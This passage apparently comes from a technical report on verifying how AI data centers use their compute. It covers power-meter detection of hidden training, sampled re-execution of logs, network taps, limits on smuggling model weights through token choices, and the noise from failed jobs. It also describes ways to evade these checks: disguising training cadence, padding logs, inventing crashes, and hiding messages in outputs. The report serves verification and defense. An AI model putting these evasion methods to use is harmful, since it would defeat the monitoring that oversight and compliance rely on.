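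The figure of two readings a second holds only if the meter does not filter out fast oscillations. At that rate, a meter can properly represent only oscillations of up to one cycle per second. Faster ones show up at a false, lower frequency, where the detector can still find them. Many real meters filter out fast oscillations to prevent this, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

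Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways of disguising the training. In 43 of 46 settings, the tracker detected training in at least 95% of five-minute observations. The strongest disguise, a variant they tested separately, hid training in 73% of observations.

A verifier can watch for much longer than five minutes, but testing each five-minute observation separately at a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day at an honest facility. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combine the observations. For each one, they calculate *p*, the share of honest observations that score at least as high, and convert it to 1/(2√*p*). An observation in the top 1% gives at least 5, and an average one gives about 0.7. They multiply these numbers as the day goes on and raise an alarm if the product passes 1,000. If observations at an honest facility are independent, the chance that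 the product ever passes 1,000 is at most 0.1%.

Against the strongest disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Most of the remaining 13% would probably never be caught, because their scores were too similar to those of honest work for the evidence to build up.

That disguise also made training less efficient. In a small experiment, a 30-million-parameter model needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality. The increase may not be the same for a large model, but if it were, an operator would have to keep nearly twice as many chip-hours out of the log, which would make the hidden run easier to find by counting chip-hours.

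The tracker suits large runs. In the main simulations, one job had 90% of the facility's peak power, and the tracker still found every run when training's share fell to 20%. But the simulated honest facility also contained four small training runs, each with about 1.25% of peak power. The detector's threshold was set so that these runs would rarely cause an alarm. The engineer's 64 chips are 0.64% of the example facility, so the tracker would almost certainly not have flagged that job.

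All these percentages depend on the simulation. Its training patterns are based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own inference model and have not compared it with recordings from real servers. Equipment that smooths a site's power to protect the grid could also remove the cadence before it reaches the meter. The verifier would then need a meter between that equipment and the chips.

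### Other loads that repeat

A cadence shows only that something in the building repeats about once a second, which may not be training. A scientific simulation can repeat in the same way, and so can servers that only run prefill under constant load. Large batches of inference, such as a company's overnight test of its model on thousands of questions, may also follow a regular cycle.

The hardware can also produce its own oscillation. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured one at 0.31–0.45 cycles per second, caused by the chip's power management. They expect it to be less of a problem at a large site because separate chips would not oscillate in step.

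Gravitational-wave researchers list the frequencies their instruments are known to produce, and discard signals that match. A verifier could make a similar list for each facility, but would then be less likely to notice training at those frequencies.

### What heat can show

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so its temperature follows its power use, but with a delay and with fast changes smoothed out. Suppose a chip is 40°C hotter at full load than when idle, and its temperature responds to changes with a time constant of ten seconds. A lasting 30% drop in power would then cool it by about 12°C. If the power dropped and recovered once a second, the temperature would change by only about 0.2°C, and monitoring tools usually report whole degrees. Real chips have several layers that warm up at different speeds, so the actual change could be larger, but temperature is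 still a poor way to detect a training cadence.

Temperature still provides some information about longer periods. It is one of the nine counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, although their overall results don't show how much it contributed. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) describes an experiment that used temperature, power and clock readings together to identify eight workloads on one workstation. Four of the workloads were small image-recognition models, and none was a language model.

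*Thermal Covert Channels on Multi-core Platforms* (2015) suggested a thermal version of the signature check. It hypothesised that if an attacker took over a program, the program's temperature record would probably stop matching its normal one. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether heat alone can verify declared AI work.

The available sensors are another obstacle. *Thermal-Aware 3D Design for Side-Channel Information Leakage* (2025) lists three ways to measure a chip's heat: the built-in sensor, an external sensor attached to the chip, and an infrared camera. The last two require removing the chip's packaging, which is impractical for thousands of working chips. The built-in sensor is easy to read, but the operator controls the software that reports its readings.

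Thermal images from space cover a whole site. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one with a resolution of 3.5 metres that shows heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin-mining center in Texas. The site uses 700 megawatts, according to *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. SatVu's marketing material, *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, says that heat from chillers and substations can show when a data center starts operating. Neither source claims that an image can distinguish AI from bitcoin mining, let alone training from inference.

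Cooling equipment can also give a rough estimate of a site's power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images. Jacobs reports in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center* that these estimates can be wrong by a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn. They are far too imprecise to check a log, but they may help inspectors find an undeclared site or notice that a supposedly closed one is still running.

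### What a label adds to an energy total

In the March example, 500 kilowatt-hours of the metered energy were unexplained. They could have come from a hidden job or from a 7% error in the predicted energy of the logged work. If probes on 64 chips had shown a training pattern for ten hours that night, a hidden job would have been the more likely explanation. If every chip's signal had matched the declared work, the verifier would have had reason to check the energy estimate first.

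A label with a time attached can also show that a chip was busy. In the A100 calculation, declared work at 15% of peak left room for hidden work equal to 58% of the chip's 16-bit capacity, partly because the formula treated the chip as free for 85% of the time. If a signature check confirmed that the chip was decoding for 98% of the time, only 2% would be left for other work. Hidden 8-bit work can run at twice the 16-bit speed, so the bound would fall to 4% of 16-bit capacity. This assumes that the check would detect any other job sharing the chip during decode. Kimpson's results suggest that it might, but they come from one chip and one small model.

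A label does not measure how much computation took place. The single-chip current detectors ignore the overall strength of the signal so that they can recognise the same kind of work at different power levels. The cadence gives the number of training steps per second but not the size of each step. At 40% utilisation and one step per second, a run on all 10,000 of the facility's H100s would do 4 × 10^18 operations per step, while a run on a single eight-chip server would do 1/1,250 as many.

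To estimate how much computation the chips did, the verifier has to combine the label with a chip count and a duration. If the engineer's 64 chips had been labelled as training for ten hours, they could have done at most 2.3 × 10^21 operations at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilisation, they would have done 9 × 10^20, and the verifier couldn't tell from the label which figure was closer to the true total.

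## Re-running logged work and recording network traffic

An operator can hide unrecorded work by overstating the work it declares, so that the total computation in the log still matches the measured total. The crude way is to add invented customer requests to the log, but the operator must also invent the answers, and a verifier who re-runs a request can see that the model would have answered differently. Logging real work and exaggerating how much computation it took is safer for the operator.

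### Computation that the operator claims but skips

The agent task in the earlier estimate had 670,000 input tokens, but a server with full caching processes only 60,500 of them. An operator could use the cache but log the task as if the server had processed every token. The answers in the log would be genuine, but the operator would be claiming up to 3.3 × 10^17 operations for a task that took as few as 3.8 × 10^16.

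In training, an operator can also claim computation it didn't do. Suppose the logged program includes a layer whose output is multiplied by zero. The operator can skip that layer, claim its computation, and still get exactly the weights that the logged program would produce.

Duplicated operations cause a related problem. For example, a training run may compute intermediate results twice to save memory. The final weights don't show whether the chips repeated the calculation or kept the first result, so Baker and colleagues leave repeated calculations out of the declared total. If a developer honestly reports a run that recomputes every forward pass, the declared total still omits a quarter of the operations that the chips execute.

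Baker and colleagues also want tests that recognise code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, such as the layer multiplied by zero. They list these tests as an open research problem.

### Checking a random sample

Re-execution normally covers only a sample of the log:

1. The operator commits to its records by sending the verifier their hashes.
2. The verifier picks records at random.
3. The operator supplies the inputs, model weights and settings for those records.
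4. Hardware that the verifier trusts repeats the work.
5. The verifier compares the output with the logged output, and the time and energy with what the log implies.

The commitment has to come before the choice, or the operator could correct just the records that the verifier had picked.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the entries are false. A randomly chosen entry is true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independently chosen entries are all true with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false entry is therefore:

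$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If 1% of entries are false, the probability that 300 samples include at least one is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This doesn't depend on the length of the log, so 300 samples work as well for a billion entries as for a million. The table uses figures from Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI.

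| Entries checked | Chance of a find if 1% are false | Chance of a find if 0.1% are false | Share of false entries ruled out if all pass (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | Above 2.95% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | Above 0.99% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% | Above 0.30% |
| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% | Above 0.10% |

The formula treats all entries alike, but their sizes differ. In the example facility's ledger, one training run accounts for 5.6 million chip-hours, while millions of customer requests together account for 1 million. A verifier who picked entries at random would almost never select the training run. The verifier should instead pick chip-hours at random and ask what ran in each.

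By that measure, 640 chip-hours of padding, enough to cover the engineer's job in March, is 0.009% of the month's chip-hours. The verifier would need about 34,000 samples for a 95% chance of finding some of it. Re-running a full chip-hour for each sample would take about 0.5% of the facility's capacity, though the verifier could avoid most of that work by re-running a few seconds from each hour.

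Re-running a sample of customer requests takes little compute. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, estimates that re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters takes 3.8 × 10^18 operations. An H100 at peak speed could do that in a little over an hour. The sample would have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who falsified 0.1% of requests.

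All these percentages assume that a false entry fails when the verifier re-runs it, but the task with the hidden cache would produce the right answer and pass. Comparing time and energy might not expose it either, because the verifier's hardware would process all 670,000 tokens that the operator logged as processed. To catch it, the verifier needs other evidence of what the operator's server did, such as traces that the settings leave in the output.

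Operators also won't want a rival government to see their model weights or customers' messages. The MIRI paper proposes doing the re-runs inside the operator's building, in a sealed area with no outside connection except a few monitored links. The operator, the verifier and a third party would each install a small computer they trust, and a result could leave only if all three computers agreed. These computers could pass the heavy arithmetic to ordinary, untrusted AI chips. They would give the chips the inputs but not the claimed output, so a compromised chip couldn't simply copy it.

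A *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the private data in it, could remove the need for the sealed area. Such proofs are slow. According to the MIRI paper, proving one pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100. Proving only a sample of requests makes the method more practical. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

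### Why a second run can give a different answer

Comparing outputs is simple only if an honest re-run gives the same output, which it might not do for two reasons. The first is deliberate randomness. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the server usually draws one at random using those probabilities. If the log includes the *seed*, the number that starts the random-number generator, the verifier can repeat the draws.

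Rounding can also make a re-run produce different output. Chips keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU adds thousands of products at a time, in an order that depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests in the batch. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the server picks when two are almost equally likely. The server then bases every later token on a different text.

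Cankaya tested whether these differences are truly random, using unmodified versions of vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs for running language models. Repeated runs matched to the last bit as long as the GPU model, the exact weights, the software versions, the way the model was split across chips, and the batch size stayed the same. Of these, only the batch size changes while a server is running, so the log needs only one extra number per step. Two different A100s gave identical results, and the content of the other requests in a batch made no difference.

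The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers. Their software let parallel parts of the chip add to the same total in whatever order they finished, and nobody can reconstruct that order afterwards. Other software for the same kind of compressed weights gave repeatable results.

A verifier may not need the operator's type of chip to re-run logged work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four Nvidia GPUs, including the A100 and H100. In tests on parts of a 4-billion-parameter model, it matched every intermediate value exactly, including 71 million values in one attention test. The program doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, although repeated runs of most such models on real GPUs gave matching results.

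Rounding can also expose false settings. Suppose the example facility generates text for 46 requests at a time, each with 4,000 tokens of context, but logs batches of 23. The operator could then claim about 1.8 times the chip time that the tokens actually took. When the verifier re-runs the work with a batch of 23, the last digits will usually differ from the committed ones. A hash of the model's final internal values is enough for this check, so the operator doesn't have to store every intermediate value.

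Re-runs can't always reveal the batch size. Cankaya found that batch size no longer affected the result when the model was reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. During text generation, some neighbouring batch sizes also gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer. Some newer software, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek's, is designed to give the same result for every batch size. This makes re-runs easier but removes the evidence of how many requests shared a step. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require software whose rounding depends on whatever the verifier wants to check.

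Cankaya tested only inference. Some common training software also adds numbers in an unpredictable order, and Cankaya didn't test the repeatable alternatives that exist. That is a large gap for a facility like the example, where training uses 78% of the month's chip-hours.

If exact repetition isn't possible, the verifier can measure how much honest re-runs differ and accept outputs within that range. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, developed to catch an attacker who smuggles a model's weights out of a company by hiding them in ordinary answers. The researchers tested it on models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters.

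### Following one request through a network tap

The verifier can't sample work that is missing from the log, however many samples it takes. A *network tap*, a device that copies the traffic on a cable, provides a second record to sample from. If recorded traffic matches nothing in the log, the verifier has found a gap. Stock exchanges already use taps to record and timestamp their traffic.

The gateway device proposed by Cankaya and colleagues, in a paper published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, would fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data center. Suppose a customer sends a prompt to the example facility:

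1. The prompt arrives encrypted, and the facility's own equipment decrypts it.
2. The gateway device overwrites parts of the packet's header that could carry a hidden message. Where it needs random values, it combines numbers supplied by the operator and the verifier, so neither controls the result.
3. It holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, because the timing of packets can also carry a message.
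4. It hashes the packet's contents and sends only the hash to the verifier. An optical splitter, a piece of glass that divides the light in a fibre, gives the operator a copy of that signal. The operator can then confirm that no confidential data went with the hash.
5. The prompt continues to the AI chips, and the answer returns through the same device.
6. The operator stores the full traffic. If the verifier later asks about a hash, the operator must produce the matching data and show which declared work accounts for it.

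If each generated token is sent in its own packet of about 200 bytes, recording the facility's 10^13 tokens a month would take 2 petabytes of storage per month. Cankaya and colleagues expect storage to be a negligible part of a data center's cost.

If the March engineer's training data came from outside, or the finished weights left the building, the tap would have recorded traffic with no matching log entry. If the engineer used data already on the cluster and left the weights there, the tap might have recorded a few commands or nothing. Cankaya and colleagues say that the device makes the results of hidden work harder to take out but doesn't directly prevent the work.

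### How much information can still get out

An operator could also hide results inside permitted traffic. When several next words are plausible, the operator can encode a message in the choice among them, and the customer's answer still reads normally.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a proposal presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, would limit this directly. All traffic from the operator's computers would pass through a device that commits to it. The verifier would pick outputs at random, and the operator would have to show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts them well. A hidden message could fit only in the part of the outputs that the computation doesn't predict.

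Information theory gives a way to measure that room. If the permitted computation gives the actual token a probability *p*, the token contains this much unexplained information:

$$\text{unexplained bits} = -\log_2 p$$

A token predicted with 99% probability contains 0.014 bits, and one predicted with 50% probability contains 1 bit. The verifier adds up the bits for the whole output. At most 2^*S* different outputs can have a total of *S* bits or fewer, so an operator who stays within that total can't use the choice of output to send more than *S* bits.

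The ICML proposal describes an architecture and a plan for a prototype, so the best available measurement comes from Rinberg and colleagues. On a 30-billion-parameter model, their test cut the information an attacker could hide to under 0.5% of the theoretical maximum of about 17 bits per token, which leaves roughly 0.1 bits per token. The verifier has to know the random seed, because without it an operator could pass off chosen words as random ones.

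Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, at 0.1 bits per token, a cluster of 200,000 GPUs generating text at full speed could leak at most 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The example facility's 10^13 tokens a month, if all were output, could carry about 125 gigabytes, so sending out its own 400-gigabyte model would take more than three months. Exact re-runs could reduce the leak to nearly zero, which is why Cankaya and colleagues treat repeatability as the main remaining problem.

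Other channels carry far less data. An operator could fake hardware failures and send a signal by choosing where each answer breaks off. At a normal failure rate, the 200,000-GPU cluster could send only about a kilobit a day this way.

These limits apply only to what leaves the cluster. They don't limit hidden computation inside it, and some valuable results are short. A month of secret research might produce a page of text, which would fit easily through a channel far too slow for a model's weights. The limits also assume that there is no other channel, such as a hidden radio or a signal on the power line. The gateway device doesn't restrict what enters the cluster, so an operator could hide instructions and data for secret work in ordinary-looking prompts.

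### MIRI's case against relying on totals

The MIRI working paper argues that totals are not enough to check compliance with the agreements that governments might want. Under Cankaya's example rules, developers must register their models, run only approved ones, and never use them for fraud or covert influence campaigns. The hardest violation to detect is running an approved model for a forbidden purpose. An answer that helps a fraudster can take the same chip time and energy as one that helps a student, so every total could still match.

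Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies each forward pass and the hardware that ran it. The argument is strongest for rules about particular uses. If an agreement only limited the size of training runs, totals could rule out a large enough violation, and collecting them would be much less intrusive. In the working paper, Cankaya asks readers whether the requirement is too ambitious.

The proposed system combines several methods:

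| Part | What it adds | What exists so far |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | A record of traffic that the operator didn't write | Commercial taps, and a software simulation of the gateway device at about 39 megabits per second |
| Re-execution | A test of whether declared work explains the recorded traffic | Exact repetition of inference, and an unoptimised program that imitates GPU rounding |
| Memory wiping | Removal of hidden models and data between jobs | Early experiments |
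| Resource accounting | A check on whether declared work would have kept the chips as busy as the operator claims | An outline |

Taps are easiest to use for inference, where a group of a few hundred chips can work behind one monitored connection. In training, chips across the whole cluster exchange large amounts of data, so the verifier would have to treat the cluster as one unit or tap its much faster internal network. Researchers don't yet know how much of a real data center's traffic a verifier could match to declared AI work, since the same cables carry traffic from remote logins, file transfers and the software that manages the machines.

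Memory wiping addresses hidden work that stays inside a machine. It works like the timed memory check described earlier, except that the random data fills all of the machine's memory and so erases whatever was there. Hidden training has to keep its weights from one step to the next, so a wipe would destroy the engineer's progress unless the engineer had copied the weights elsewhere, perhaps past a network tap.

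Cankaya estimates that wiping the working memory of a group of servers takes tens of minutes, and wiping their built-in drives takes hours. A 30-minute wipe each day would use about 2% of the facility's chip time. The method fails if another machine can store the random data and answer in time. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

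Resource accounting is the part closest to reconciliation. The verifier would use the re-runs to model how much memory, memory bandwidth and arithmetic the declared work needed at each moment, then compare the model with the number of tokens or training updates the cluster produced. A mismatch could expose the false batch sizes in the earlier example, or chips with spare capacity. The working paper describes this in two short paragraphs and leaves the details to research that others have not yet published.

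## Legitimate computation that no log explains

An honest operator's chips also do work that never appears in an activity log. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ModelLess*, studied about 4,000 chips that the Chinese technology company Ant Group kept for rarely used models. About 3,000 of them received no valid customer requests in the two weeks examined. Their counters still showed activity because automatic *health checks* kept testing whether the models were working. A verifier who compared the request log with the counters would have found activity on these chips with no matching requests.

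The example facility's ledger had 100,000 unexplained chip-hours. To judge whether that is suspicious, the verifier needs to know how much unexplained chip time an honest facility of that size would have.

### Where unlogged work comes from

Training software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, which here means a copy of the model and its training state, not a hash of the log. When a chip fails, the run restarts from the latest checkpoint and repeats the steps since then. Chip counters and power meters record the repeated steps, but the final model shows no trace of them.

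Everything in the table takes up chip time, but only some of it involves many operations. The *job scheduler*, the software that assigns chips to jobs, already records much of what the table lists.

| Source | Operations on the AI chips | Energy | Record that could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed job | Normal until the crash | Normal until the crash | Scheduler's record of how the job ended |
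| Repeated training steps | As many as the first time | As much as the first time | Step numbers before and after the restart |
| Debugging | Usually few | Low to normal | Scheduler record, saved code |
| Hardware tests | Many in a stress test, few in a health check | Varies in the same way | Maintenance record, test results |
| Compilation | Almost none | Waiting power, plus the ordinary processors | Build log |
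| Data processing | Few if ordinary processors do the work | Waiting power, plus the ordinary processors | Scheduler record, output files |
| Evaluations | Normal while the model runs, none during scoring | Varies in the same way | Test results, model calls |
| Chips held in reserve | None | Idle power, or more if a model is loaded | Scheduler record, chip counters |
| Slow chips | No extra | Some extra, because other chips wait | Step times, temperatures, error records |
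| Non-AI jobs | Few to many | Low to high | Scheduler record, the user's project files |

### Failed and cancelled jobs

Three studies cover clusters used to develop models. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) examines clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) analyses two clusters at Meta. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a Japanese cluster that one team used for a medical language model.

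| Cluster | Period | Size | How jobs ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | March–August 2023 | 4,704 A100s, about 680,000 GPU jobs | About 40% failed, using 10% of GPU time. Users cancelled about 7%, which used over 60%. |
| Meta | 11 months in 2023–24 | 24,000 A100s, 4 million jobs | On the larger cluster, 60% finished and 24% failed. Hardware failures hit 0.2% of jobs, which made up 18.7% of run time. |
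| SAKURAONE | December 2024–March 2025 | About 800 H100s | 16.9% failed, using 0.3% of GPU time. Users cancelled jobs that used 73.5%. |

Most failed jobs use little chip time because they stop almost immediately, for example when a program can't find a file. Hardware faults account for more of it because they interrupt long runs. In Shanghai, infrastructure problems caused 11% of failures but accounted for over 82% of the chip time that failed jobs used. Checkpoints preserved most of the work done by the jobs in Meta's 18.7%.

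Cancelled jobs are a bigger problem for a verifier. Developers often schedule more training steps than they expect to need, then cancel the run when the model stops improving. If the Shanghai laboratory had logged only completed jobs, its log would have omitted 70–80% of the GPU time. Some of its jobs also stalled without an error message and held their chips until somebody noticed.

Kokolis and colleagues estimate how much of a long, high-priority run's time is productive:

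$$\text{productive share} \approx \frac{1 - N r\,(u + \Delta t/2)}{1 + w/\Delta t}$$

*N* is the number of servers, *r* is the number of failures per server per day, and *u* is the time a restart takes. Δ*t* is the time between checkpoints, and *w* is the time it takes to save one. All times are in days. On average, a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the run loses Δ*t*/2 of work. For large, long runs, the formula agreed with simulations to within about 5%.

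The example facility's training run uses 78% of the chips, or about 970 servers. Meta's two clusters had 2.34 and 6.50 failures per thousand server-days, and at those rates the run would have about 70 to 190 failures in the month. The run would be productive 72–87% of the time if it saved a checkpoint every hour, each save took five minutes and each restart took 5 to 20 minutes, all of which are typical of Meta's clusters.

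The lower failure rate may be more accurate for H100s. *SAKURAONE* reports 21 faults in three months, or about 2.3 per thousand server-days, including faults in network switches. Saving checkpoints can also be much faster. The Shanghai laboratory made it 3.6 to 58.7 times faster by letting training continue during the save.

When chips run slowly, the same operations take more chip-hours. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that the slowdowns that make a training run's cadence drift can cut its speed by tens of percent. They also cite Meta's report on training Llama 3, in which temperature changed the speed by 1–2% over a day. In the example facility, 2% of the training run is about 110,000 chip-hours, which is more than the ledger's total unexplained amount.

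### Chips that wait

*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (Lei, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports the activity of 756 Nvidia GPUs at a university over 31 days. In jobs lasting at least two hours, the GPUs were active for 61% of the time. They had no program loaded for 24% of the time, for instance while a job downloaded a model. They had a program loaded but did almost nothing for the other 15%.

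An idle chip uses much more power when a program is loaded on it. One L40S drew about 110 watts with an inactive program loaded and 35 watts without one. In an experiment, power stayed high after more than half an hour of inactivity.

The example facility's 400,000 idle chip-hours would use 29,000 kilowatt-hours at 72.5 watts, the power an idle H100 draws. If every idle chip kept a model loaded, and this raised its power by the same factor as on the L40S, the total would be about 91,000 kilowatt-hours. The difference is nearly 140 times the energy the engineer's job used, so a ledger that records only "idle" leaves the facility's expected energy use highly uncertain.

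Chips that serve customers sit idle the most, because operators reserve enough of them for the busiest moments, as *Valve* (2026) explains. Lei and colleagues replayed five sets of request times and lengths from commercial services on L40S chips. The chips were loaded but inactive for 14–76% of the time, depending on the service. At Ant Group, 1,100 of the chips studied received requests in an ordinary week. Shi and colleagues calculated that, for 47.8% of the time, these chips had already been idle for at least a minute. They had selected services with little traffic, so chips in a busy service would probably spend less time in such gaps.

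Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and then trains on them, also leaves chips idle, because those that finish generating early have to wait for the longest answers. In tests on text-to-database queries and mathematics problems, *TIDE* (2026) found that idle and inefficiently used chips wasted 17–40% of the GPU-hours in each training step.

During an evaluation, the GPU spends part of its time waiting. When the Shanghai laboratory tested a model on programming tasks, the job spent 29.5% of its time loading the model and preparing data, and another 19% running the programs that the model had written. The GPU generated text for about half the time, so a token count would account for only about half of the chip-hours.

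### A provisional noise budget

We can use these measurements to roughly estimate how many chip-hours at the example facility an honest operator's log would leave unexplained. We assume that the log records only tokens sent to customers and training steps that contributed to the final model, and that the verifier knows how fast the chips generate tokens and run training steps.

| Source | Measured elsewhere | Assumed for the facility | Chip-hours in the month |
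|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated training steps | 2.34 to 6.50 failures per thousand server-days | Hourly checkpoints, and each failure stops the whole run | 270,000 to 740,000 |
| Restarting and saving checkpoints | Approximate times at Meta | The same times | 450,000 to 830,000 |
| Changes in temperature | Speed varies by 1–2% over a day | The verifier measured the run at its fastest | 56,000 to 110,000 |
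| Loaded chips waiting for customers | 14–76% of the time in replayed traffic | The same share of 1 million chip-hours | 140,000 to 760,000 |
| Small jobs, including debugging and evaluations | 1.8% of GPU time for single-server jobs, 4.6% for jobs on up to four servers | The same shares, and none of these jobs is in the log | 120,000 to 310,000 |

The total is about 1 million to 2.8 million chip-hours, or 14–38% of the month's chip-hours. This excludes the 500,000 already recorded in the ledger as idle time and repair. The high figure is probably too high, since it assumes that everything goes badly in the same month, but even the low figure is 1,600 times the size of the engineer's job.

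Most of this computation is easy to explain with better records. The ledger takes its job times from the scheduler, so it already counts the first four rows under training or customer requests. That would leave only the small jobs, which would normally use slightly more than the ledger's 100,000 unexplained chip-hours.

Repeated steps would add roughly 4 × 10^23 to 1.1 × 10^24 operations at 40% utilisation, between one and four times the number used to train GPT-3. Restarting and waiting would take up chip time but add almost no operations. A verifier who measures operations can therefore ignore much of the chip time in the table, but still has to account for the repeated steps.

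A verifier using utilisation figures can easily count lost time twice. Suppose the training run makes progress 80% of the time and uses 50% of peak capacity while it does. Its average utilisation is then 40%, which already includes the interruptions. A verifier who used 40% and then allowed another 20% for failures would excuse 1.1 million chip-hours a second time, enough for about 1.6 × 10^24 hidden operations at 40% utilisation.

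*Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025), which covers Google's own AI chips, avoids this by dividing efficiency into three parts: how much of the time a job had all its chips available, how much of that time the job made progress, and how well the program used the chips. A verifier can multiply the three shares without counting the same hour twice.

No published study appears to compare a cluster's complete activity log with independent measurements and report the unexplained share. Lei and colleagues come closest. They attributed 93% of the GPUs' energy to users' jobs and the other 7% to chips that were unallocated or had no program loaded. This shows which job had each chip, but not whether the job did what its owner claimed. They also left out readings that they couldn't reliably match to a job, as well as data from users who opted out of collection, and a verifier would have to count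 both.

Public datasets don't fill the gap. Vercellino and colleagues note that several record real AI jobs or requests but give little detail about the power these jobs and requests used.

### Giving every chip a state

The simplest improvement is to log every job when it starts, so that failed, cancelled and maintenance jobs also have entries. For a restarted training run, the log should also record where the run stopped and where it resumed. If a run stopped at step 41,300 and resumed from step 40,000, the chips had to repeat 1,300 steps.

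Current records are often not good enough to explain legitimate computation. Kokolis and colleagues say they lack a reliable way to track unproductive time across Meta's clusters. The *SAKURAONE* team had to reconstruct faults partly from staff messages with imprecise times.

An operator could also invent a crash. It could continue the real run from step 41,300, claim to have gone back to step 40,000, and use the time supposedly spent repeating those 1,300 steps for something else. Re-running the steps would not expose this, because the chips did compute them once. The verifier would need evidence from the time of the claimed repetition, such as hardware error records or a power signal that matches the declared training.

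The operator could also cover the time between jobs by giving every chip exactly one state for every second. The states might be training, repeating steps, restarting, serving, loaded but waiting, empty, testing, under repair and unknown. The hours in all states would have to add up to 7.2 million, which also prevents double counting.

Lei and colleagues already do a simple version of this with three states. They call a loaded chip inactive if its computing and memory activity stay below 5% and its communication stays below 1 gigabyte a second. Their records use 20–100 megabytes per server per day, so the example facility would need at most about 4 terabytes a month. With records that detailed, the verifier would notice if a chip marked as under repair did hours of heavy arithmetic.

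The verifier can also observe the facility to learn its normal failure rate and waiting time, but one month may be too short because failure rates vary. On Meta's larger cluster, the rate ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 failures per thousand server-days over a year. SAKURAONE had 13 faults in January 2025 and three in March.

If the verifier sets a fixed allowance for lost work based on an observed period, the operator has a reason to make that period look inefficient. It could save checkpoints rarely while inspectors watch, then save them more often afterwards and use the spare hours for hidden work. The verifier could instead keep recording failures and restart times and calculate the expected loss from them each month.

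### Limiting the miscellaneous category

Some legitimate jobs will still not fit any category. The Shanghai study has a class called "Other" for unclassified jobs, and Lei and colleagues sort jobs by keywords in their names and other job data. The person who submits a job usually chooses its name, so the engineer could have called the March job "cluster test".

A broad miscellaneous category gives operators an approved place to hide undeclared work. If the example facility could put 2% of its chip-hours there, it would have 144,000 a month. At 40% utilisation, those chip-hours could supply about 2 × 10^23 operations. Over five months, the total would exceed 10^24, the strictest proposed limit on a training run, even though the ledger would balance every month.

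A cap of 0.5% would reduce the category to 36,000 chip-hours a month. The engineer's 640 chip-hours would make up 1.8% of that, so a random sample of about 170 chip-hours would have a 95% chance of including part of the job. The verifier would need to sample about 34,000 chip-hours from the whole facility to have the same chance. For each chosen hour, the operator would have to produce the code and results, and the verifier could re-run some of the work. If the operator hadn't kept the code and results, the job would count as unexplained.

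The cap would also need a cumulative limit, because 36,000 chip-hours a month add up to about 6 × 10^23 operations in a year at 40% utilisation, twice as many as training GPT-3 took. Restricting miscellaneous jobs to one server each would make it harder to use them for a large training run, and would probably inconvenience few honest users, since 77% of SAKURAONE's jobs ran on one server.

The right cap depends on the agreement. The large-scale use that Baker and colleagues want to detect couldn't fit under a cap of 0.5%, since even 1,000 chips working for one month would use 720,000 chip-hours, twenty times what the cap allows. An operator could still label part of the hidden work as repairs or repeated training steps, so those categories need their own limits and samples.

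## The smallest discrepancy that reconciliation can detect

Even if the example facility logged every job and kept every category within its cap, its measured and declared operations would never match exactly. How large a residual must be to suggest hidden work depends on the size of the errors. No published study seems to give those errors for a whole AI data center, so the calculations below use invented values of 3% of peak capacity for the daily random error and 2% for the systematic error. With those errors, a verifier could reliably detect hidden work over 30 days only if it used at least about 6.8% of peak capacity. That is 1.8 × 10^24 operations, more than five times what training GPT-3 took.

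### Random and systematic errors

A *random error* changes from day to day. Changes in the length of customer requests, for example, might make the verifier's estimate too high on Monday and too low on Tuesday. A *systematic error* stays the same. If the verifier overestimates the energy per token of the facility's main model, every day's estimate is wrong in the same direction.

The usual measure of an error's typical size is its *standard deviation*, σ. If errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, about two-thirds of them are smaller than one standard deviation and 95% are smaller than two. Averaging over *T* days divides the random part by √*T* and leaves the systematic part unchanged. Independent errors combine through their squares:

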